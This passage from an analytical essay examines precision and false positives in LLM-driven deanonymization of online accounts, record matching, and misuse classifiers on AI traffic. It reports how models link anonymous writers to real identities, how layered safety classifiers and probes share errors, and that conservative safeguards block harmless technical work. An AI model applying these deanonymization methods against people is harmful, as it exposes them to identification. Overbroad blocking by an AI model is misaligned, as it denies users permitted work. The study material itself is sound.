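The next table shows what we can conclude from the experiment at other query match rates. It assumes a recall of 9 percent and, generously, that the system never returns the wrong candidate for a query that has a match.

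| Query match rate | Precision if the rate is 1 in 5,000 | Precision if the rate is 3 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 1.5% |

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system can be precise when one query in ten has a match, and some evidence that it can be when one in 100 does. To establish 90 percent precision when one query in 10,000 has a match, the researchers would need to run about three million unmatched queries without a false positive.

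Lermen and colleagues call the result surprising, and they conjecture more broadly that the system would probably find some of the few identifiable people. They warn that recall at a fixed precision has high variance when matches are rare, and that accurate estimates would require rerunning the attack many times, which would be prohibitively expensive. Partly for this reason, they didn't test their strongest version, which ranks the proposed matches against each other in a tournament, so that one query's score depends on the others. The tournament version produced the 35 percent projected for a million candidates, and the simpler versions produced the 9 percent.

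Rare matches and a large candidate pool were also never tested together. The 9 percent recall applies to a pool of 10,000. If the false-positive identification rate really were one in a million at that size, it would rise to about one in 10,000 in a pool of a million similar candidates at the same threshold. If one query in 10,000 had a match, precision would then be about 8 percent, even if recall did not fall.

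Another of their findings is hard to reconcile with the 9 percent recall. They ranked all the queries, matched and unmatched, by similarity to the closest candidate, and the ranking was barely better than random order at putting the matched queries first. Yet a recall of 9 percent with no false positives requires about 450 matched queries to score higher than all 5,000 unmatched ones. Both findings can hold if the similarity score separates the two groups only at the very top of the ranking, or if the attack used a different score.

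### Whether false-positive rates carry over to real accounts

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall. They argue that the false-positive rate should still hold for real accounts, because there is no reason to expect a well-calibrated system to make more wrong guesses about an average account than about the ones they tested. They conclude that when the system returns an answer, it is likely to be right in any setting.

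The first step makes some sense, because a cautious system should return nothing when an account reveals little to match on. But the researchers' own results are mixed. In separate experiments, they gave a language model a description of each person and let it search the web for a name.

| People | Number | Right | Wrong | Precision | Wrong answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 7% |
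| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 20% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 3% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 6% |

The career group fits the argument because their comments were less distinctive and the system mostly gave no answer rather than a wrong one. The academics don't fit it, since the system identified a smaller share of them than of the Hacker News users and made nearly three times as many errors per person. But there were only 25 academics, so the 95 percent interval for their error rate runs from about 9 to 39 percent. The scientists are the only group whose identities were meant to be secret. The AI company Anthropic had published their interview transcripts with identifying details removed, so the researchers had to judge the answers by hand.

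The argument also depends on the system being well calibrated. Calibration can change with the model and its tools, so an error rate measured for one set-up is a poor guide to another. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested 15 set-ups on 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public information about a real person. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89 to 97 percent of the names given with "high" or "very high" confidence were right, compared with 18 to 45 percent of all the names they gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not among those six, was right 97 percent of the time when its confidence was "very high" but 44 percent of the time when it was "high". Another model's "very high" answers fell from 99 to 55 percent correct when it lost access to web search.

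The second step of the argument fails even if the false-positive rate carries over. In the LinkedIn test with 89,000 candidates, the system answered 55 percent of queries correctly and about 6 percent incorrectly. If real accounts are harder to match, and the system finds only 5.5 percent of matches but still gives a wrong answer to 6 percent of queries, precision falls from 90 to about 47 percent. It falls by the same amount if recall stays at 55 percent but only one query in ten has a match, assuming that queries without a match also get a wrong answer 6 percent of the time.

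That last assumption may be too optimistic, because a true match in the pool often outscores the lookalikes and so prevents a wrong answer. When the true match is missing, the best lookalike ranks first, and only the threshold can keep it from being accepted.

### Identifying authors among thousands of texts

Large searches for anonymous writers predate language models. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, compared writing style across 100,000 blogs. They took three posts from a blog and tried to find the rest of that blog in the pool. Their method ranked the right blog first about 20 percent of the time and in the top 20 about 35 percent. Accepting only confident matches raised precision from 20 to over 80 percent but halved the number of correct matches, so they identified about 10 percent of the blogs.

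This test also used split accounts, and every query had a match. When Narayanan and colleagues looked for a different blog by the same author, a simpler version of their method found it about 12 percent of the time. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post announcing the results, says that accuracy "drops off gently" as authors are added and expresses confidence that the methods would keep working in larger pools. Lermen and colleagues make much the same argument about language models. Their system has far higher recall, but it also has richer evidence, because it uses what people reveal about themselves as well as how they write.

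In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) searched a machine-learning conference's anonymous paper reviews for ones written by the same person. The conference received between 27,095 and 75,501 reviews a year. Embeddings first cut the pool to 2,000 reviews. A language model then compared these in groups of ten and kept the two best matches from each group, repeating this until no more than 20 were left.

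Nine reviewers supplied 25 test cases and checked the lists for their own reviews. At least one of their reviews appeared in the top five in 28 percent of cases and in the top 20 in 44 percent (11 of 25). A random list of 20 would include one about 0.1 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the top-20 rate runs from about 27 to 63 percent, and it should be wider because several cases came from the same people.

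These figures measure how often a list contains a right answer, which is different from precision. If each reviewer had written four other reviews that year, a list of 20 could contain at most four right answers, so a hit in 44 percent of cases would mean that between 2 and 9 percent of the listed reviews were by the right person. The method also returns a list for someone who wrote no other reviews, and every item on that list would be wrong. Zhang and Zhang did not report how often the system could detect such cases.

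### Studies since February 2026

Lermen and colleagues did not release their code or processed data, to limit misuse, so anyone repeating the test of rare matches would have to rebuild it. Later studies have tested related attacks instead.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested language models on a well-known set of anonymous Netflix film ratings. With the least information per person, the models identified 79.2 percent of people, while a classical matching method identified 56.0 percent. The gap was much wider in the LinkedIn test, where an adapted classical method had a recall of only 0.1 percent at 90 percent precision. The classical method was designed for structured ratings, so its near-total failure on written profiles is partly due to the kind of data.

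Wen and Li used synthetic interviews that all describe people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves, so every transcript had an answer that a search could find. They caution against reading their results as the risk for a whole population. They also ran searches on all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection and, after several rounds of checking, accepted matches for 43 of them (3.4 percent). They did not know the interviewees' identities, so they could not calculate precision or recall.

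A more recent study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tested whether language models could name the author of a single text without a candidate pool or web access. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 conference reviews that had never been public, and the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended on how much of a person's writing it had seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, did not name the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

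This finding is also relevant to the tests by Lermen and colleagues, who suspect that their models had seen Hacker News and Reddit in training. If so, a model might recognise both halves of a split account from memory. They point out that longer reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. But accounts too new or too obscure to be in the training data could still be harder to link.

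Texts by writers a model cannot identify are similar to unmatched queries, because the model has no right answer to give. On the public texts that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 percent confidence in a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were right. Only 0.3 percent of all its answers gave a wrong name with at least 80 percent confidence. In a collection where it could identify the writer of one text in 10,000, that rate would produce at least 30 confident wrong names for every right one. The number would be lower if the model is less confident about writers it cannot identify, which is possible, but the published rate comes from a mixture of both kinds of writer.

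A direct test would measure errors on unmatched queries separately. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) does this for people's conversations with chatbots. It divides users into those with known conversations in the candidate pool and those without, then plots the share of the first group that the system correctly identifies against the share of the second group that it wrongly matches to someone in the pool. Embeddings did better than random guessing and an older method based on short character sequences. With enough users outside the pool, such a plot could show whether the system can achieve an error rate of one in a million.

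## Raising precision, and deciding when low precision is acceptable

To raise precision, a designer has to increase either the odds of a match before acceptance or the likelihood ratio. Searching a narrower pool increases those odds. Using a stricter threshold, adding a second check or sometimes giving no answer can increase the likelihood ratio.

### Thresholds, pools and abstention

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to improve precision, and it can be very effective. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, raising it from 4.26 to 5.61 cut the false-positive rate a thousandfold while recall fell from 96 to 65 percent, so the likelihood ratio rose almost 700-fold. The gain may be smaller with real scores. The sanctions matcher that gave two different men a match score of 0.98 would have treated them as the same person at almost any threshold. Once most of the remaining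 false positives are pairs like that, a stricter threshold loses true matches and removes few false ones.

Narrowing the pool reduces recall less if the searcher has good evidence of where the match is likely to be. Suppose a search for one person in a million records has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. On average, it returns 0.9 right candidates and ten wrong ones, a precision of about 8 percent. If the searcher has good reason to think the person lived in a district with 10,000 records, searching only that district cuts the average number of wrong candidates to 0.1. Precision rises to about 90 percent, even if such guesses about the district are wrong one time in 20.

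That gain depends on the matcher not already using the address. If it was, most of the false matches probably came from the right district, and removing the other 990,000 records changes little. Relatives also tend to live near each other, so the local records may produce more false matches per record than the rest.

Abstention means giving no answer when the evidence is thin. A high threshold does this for every pair, but a designer can also be stricter with particular kinds of record. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a matching system built at Walmart and tested on six public datasets. The system groups candidate pairs by how many fields both records have filled in, and sets a stricter threshold for pairs with fewer. It can also veto a pair whatever its score, for example when both records contain a phone number and the numbers clearly differ.

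Purity is 100 percent when no group mixes records of different entities. On a music dataset, the separate thresholds raised purity from 77.7 to 86.1 percent, and vetoes raised it to 89.7. On restaurant listings, the thresholds raised it only from 51.6 to 53.1 percent, but vetoes raised it to 84.4. Vetoes slightly lowered purity on three of the other datasets.

In a search for one person, a tie is another reason to abstain. If two candidates fit the query equally well and only one can be correct, neither has more than a 50% chance of being the right person, however high their scores.

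### Two stages and shared errors

A second check can raise precision far more than any of these, but only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a search covers 10 million pairs, of which 100 are matches, a prevalence of 1 in 100,000. It has two stages, each with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001. The first stage accepts 90 matches and about 10,000 non-matches, a precision of 0.9 percent. The second stage examines only the accepted pairs. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it multiplies the odds that an accepted pair is a match by 900, as the first stage did. It then accepts 81 of the matches and about ten of the non-matches, which raises precision to 89 percent.

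This result depends on the second stage rejecting 999 of every 1,000 non-matches it receives. But it receives only the non-matches that the first stage wrongly accepted, and these may be harder to reject than ordinary ones. If half of them would always pass the second stage too, precision is only 1.6 percent.

| First-stage false positives that always fool the second stage | Non-matches finally accepted | Precision |
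|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,009 | 7.4% |
| Half | 5,005 | 1.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Precision in the bottom row is lower than after one stage because the second stage discards nine matches and no non-matches. Anyone evaluating a second stage should therefore measure its false-positive rate on pairs that the first stage wrongly accepted. A rate measured on random non-matches can be hundreds of times too low.

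Matches that are easy for the first stage to detect are probably also easy for the second, so recall after both stages may be closer to 90 than to 81 percent. This would hardly change the precision in the lower rows.

### When a second check is independent

The library's records for Margaret Ellis and her daughter show the same name and address, and a date of birth is missing. A second matcher that reads these records would use the same facts as the first. A better model may weigh those facts more sensibly, but it cannot recover the missing date. Phoning the house would give the librarian evidence that neither record contains, and the answer doesn't depend on how alike the records look. Comparing photographs would also add evidence, but less, because mothers and daughters often look alike.

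A second model given the same data can still help if the first one didn't use all of it. In the account-linking test with 89,000 candidates, the reasoning step roughly doubled recall at 90 percent precision because the language model used details that embeddings miss.

Published figures on misuse classifiers give a rough idea of how much two models can overlap in what they flag. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that check conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One system used a single classifier and flagged 0.038 percent of real traffic. Another screened all traffic with a small classifier and sent about 10 percent of it to a larger one. Its two text classifiers were language models with similar training, and the system flagged 0.036 percent.

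The two-stage system flagged nearly as much as the single classifier. If the two stages had made independent errors and most flags had been false, it should have flagged only about a tenth as much. Either the stages share most of their errors or most of the flags are correct, since both stages should flag a truly harmful conversation. The published rates are not enough to tell which, and the systems also used different underlying models. The small classifier was meant to save money rather than raise precision, and the new system cut computing costs by a factor of 5.4.

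Cunningham and colleagues later added a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers computed inside the language model as it writes. The probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with a text classifier caught more harmful exchanges than either alone. They measured agreement on exchanges in which testers sought harmful information, so the lower agreement is better evidence about missed cases than about false flags.

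A probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a probe classified the cases where its score was very high or very low, and a language model classified the rest, about 8 percent. Together they had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Every extra stage can also lose matches. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of how to screen web requests for attacks, put filters that use little compute in front of a more capable model. Each filter passed on the fifth of the traffic it ranked most suspicious. For one family of attacks absent from the training data, the more capable model alone caught 99 percent. The combined system caught 79 percent with a small language model as the filter, and 19 percent with a simpler filter based on short sequences of text.

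### Checking accepted pairs against each other

When a system groups two records only because both match a third, it can check those matches again by comparing the two records directly. If the matcher rejects the pair, at least one of its three decisions is wrong.

De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025), in *TransClean*, use these contradictions to find false links. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the matcher on the pairs that each group implies but that the matcher has not yet compared.
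2. Start with the groups that contain the most rejections. Pick out the links most likely to be false, such as the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group.
3. Ask a reviewer to label those links, remove the false ones and retrain the matcher on the labels.
4. Split any group in which the matcher still rejects more implied pairs than it accepts. Review the remaining groups that contain any rejection.
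5. Restore a removed link if the matcher accepts every pair that the link would imply, or if a reviewer confirms it.

The tests used five datasets, ranging from 2,300 listings for computer monitors to 868,000 records of invented companies, with budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs. DistilBERT and CLER are matchers based on language models. The F1 scores include every pair of records within each group.

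| Dataset | Matcher | Label budget | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | DistilBERT | 10,000 | 0.04% | 69.5% |
| Companies | CLER | 10,000 | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Songs | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Cameras | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Cameras | CLER | 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Monitors | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Products from 3,259 shops | DistilBERT | 10,000 | 2.2% | 64.5% |

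De Meer Pardo and Braschler report an average gain of 24.4 points. The seven runs in the table average 20.9 points, but the average is 24.4 without the CLER run on cameras, which gained 0.01 points. Neither average is a good guide to what a user should expect, because two runs that started near zero account for almost all of the gain. The other five gained between 0 and about 6 points.

Those two runs show how badly chaining can reduce the precision of a matcher that looks adequate. On the company data, 85.9 percent of the pairs that DistilBERT accepted directly were correct, but precision after grouping was 0.02 percent. TransClean raised that to 94.7 percent but lost 36 percent of the correct pairs. With CLER, the better matcher, it raised precision from 87.5 to 98.5 percent and lost only 1.9 percent of the correct pairs.

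The labels in these runs came from the datasets' known answers, so the results don't include reviewers' mistakes. When a small language model supplied most of the labels, F1 with DistilBERT fell below its starting point on both cameras and monitors. With those labels, the method removed 88 percent of the correct pairs on cameras.

Some false links produce no contradiction. If the library's system merges Margaret Ellis's only record with her daughter's only record, the merger implies no other pairs to check. If each person has several records that look alike in the same way, the matcher may accept all the implied pairs too.

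Pavani and colleagues prevent bad groups from forming instead of repairing them afterwards. In their example, a record containing only the name "Sakura Sushi" matches one restaurant in Portland and another in Seattle, so ordinary chaining merges the two restaurants. Their "verified merge" first groups each record with its best-scoring neighbour, without chaining. When a link connects two of the resulting groups, the system picks up to three typical records from each and compares every selected record from one group with every selected record from the other. A single veto or score below the threshold stops the merger. The two restaurants' different phone numbers would therefore keep them separate.

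The table gives F1 over pairs for the first step alone, for ordinary chaining and for the verified merge.

| Dataset | Records | No chaining | Chaining | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Citations (Cora) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Computer science papers | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
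| Songs | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

On the songs, the verified merge did much better than chaining but worse than not merging groups. Precision before merging was only 50.9 percent, and the same matcher made the extra comparisons, so they repeated many of its errors.

In Pavani and colleagues' results on the settlements, chaining reduced precision from 99.4 percent before merging to 72 percent. This contradicts their conclusion that chaining is safe when precision before merging is above 90 percent.

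### When low precision is worth acting on

Some searches are useful even when most of their results are wrong. Let *P* be the probability that a flagged pair is a match, *B* the benefit of acting on a true match and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

*PB* − (1 − *P*)*C*

This is positive when

*P* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

In terms of odds, acting pays when the odds of a match exceed *C*/*B*.

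Suppose a clerk's check costs £1, whether or not the pair matches, and finding a duplicate saves £100. Then *C* is £1, *B* is £99, and checking is worthwhile when precision is above 1 percent. In the two-stage example, precision is just too low after one stage, at 0.9 percent, but high enough after two stages with shared errors, at 1.6 percent.

If accusing an innocent person of fraud does 99 times as much harm as a correct accusation does good, precision has to exceed 99 percent to justify an accusation, so even the 89 percent from two independent stages is too low. People will disagree about that ratio, partly because the harm falls on the accused while the benefit goes to somebody else. A flag that doesn't justify an accusation can still justify a check, which may produce new evidence that raises the odds that the person committed fraud.

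The rule applies to each pair, not to the average of a list. At its low threshold, the town library's system had a precision of 20 percent. That threshold accepted 180 more pairs than the middle one, but only eight of them were matches, a precision of 4.4 percent. If acting is worthwhile only when precision is above 10 percent, the librarian should leave out those extra pairs, even though the precision of the whole list is high enough.

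### The limit set by reviewers' time

The calculation for the clerk assumes that each check costs the same no matter how many there are, and that the clerk recognises every match. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains why neither assumption may hold for a person monitoring a computer network for attacks.

Axelsson imagines a small network that logs a million records a day, with one security officer who also has other duties. Two intrusions occur each day, each affecting about ten records, so about 2 in every 100,000 records come from an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66 percent if the detector catches every intrusion and 58 percent if it catches 70 percent of them. If the log is grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day.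 A rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 a day, and precision falls to about 2 percent.

Judged by the clerk's costs, a precision of 2 percent would be good enough. Axelsson argues that the officer would by then be ignoring the alarms, and that low precision could teach someone to do this even when there is time to investigate every alarm. Axelsson thought even 50 percent false alarms would probably be too many. The evidence was indirect. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so it came from studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

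When reviewers are inattentive, precision must be higher for a review to be worthwhile. If they recognise only a share *r* of the true matches they see, a check that costs *c* and could save *V* is worthwhile only when precision exceeds *c*/(*rV*). The students who sorted images of blood cells missed about half of the cancerous cells when these appeared in only 10 percent of the images. If the clerk missed half of the matches, the required precision would double to 2 percent, so 1.6 percent would no longer be enough.

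Staffing also limits how many false flags a service can handle. A service with 10 million conversations a day and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false flags daily. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 people working full time.

### Misuse classifiers on AI traffic

AI companies face this problem when they look for misuse among millions of ordinary conversations. Some publish the share of real traffic that their classifiers flag. This flag rate includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, but it does limit precision. If the flag rate is φ, the earlier relation between prevalence, precision and recall becomes

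precision = π*R*/φ

Since recall cannot exceed 1, precision cannot exceed π/φ.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Its probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. The researchers don't report how much of the traffic was harmful, so the table assumes three values. It also assumes that the classifiers miss nothing, which makes every figure an upper limit.

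| Assumed prevalence | Probe alone | Earlier system | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 0.26% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

At least one exchange in 4,000 would have to be harmful for half of the final system's flags to be right. The probe's much lower precision matters little, because a false flag from the probe only triggers one more automatic check.

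A false-positive rate measured on a test set can be far from the rate on ordinary traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe from the company Reflection AI on conversations of which 45 percent contained harm. It detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages and flagged 5.44 percent of the benign conversations. If it also detected 93.1 percent of the harmful conversations, its precision on the test set would be about 93 percent. At the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 benign coding sessions.

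If one session in 10,000 were harmful, precision would be about 0.17 percent with the test set's false-positive rate and 1.6 percent with the coding sessions' rate. Precision on real traffic would probably fall between the two, since that traffic includes some legitimate security work that resembles an attack. A stricter threshold flagged only three of the coding sessions, or 0.09 percent. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 0.02 to 0.27 percent, so precision could be anywhere from 3 to 33 percent, even if the stricter threshold did not lower recall.

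Low precision is easier to accept when a flag only puts a conversation in a queue for human review. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation after responding and gives it a priority score for reviewers. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 10,000 deserved a flag, 10 million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 0.8 percent. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most likely cases, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But they measured recall against the stronger classifier's judgements, which may be wrong.

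A flag can also change the answer a user gets. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a guide for developers, Anthropic calls these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to early company figures reported by Tech Jacks Solutions.

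If the safeguards flagged 5 percent of sessions and one session in 10,000 was truly dangerous, at most 0.2 percent of the flagged sessions were dangerous. By the cost rule, that is acceptable if stopping a dangerous session does at least 500 times as much good as a weaker answer does harm to a legitimate user. For severe harms the ratio could easily be higher. These figures are averages, though, and the burden is uneven, because a biologist may trigger the safeguards every day while most users never do.

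*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If they catch the same harmful requests while blocking only 45 percent as many requests overall, precision has risen by a factor of about 2.2.

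Anthropic also uses evidence from outside the conversation. According to an Anthropic help page, the safeguards on its Opus models take account of "account trust signals". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the version of the same model intended for such work. A verified hospital laboratory that asks about dangerous viruses all day is much less likely to mean harm than an unknown user who asks the same questions.
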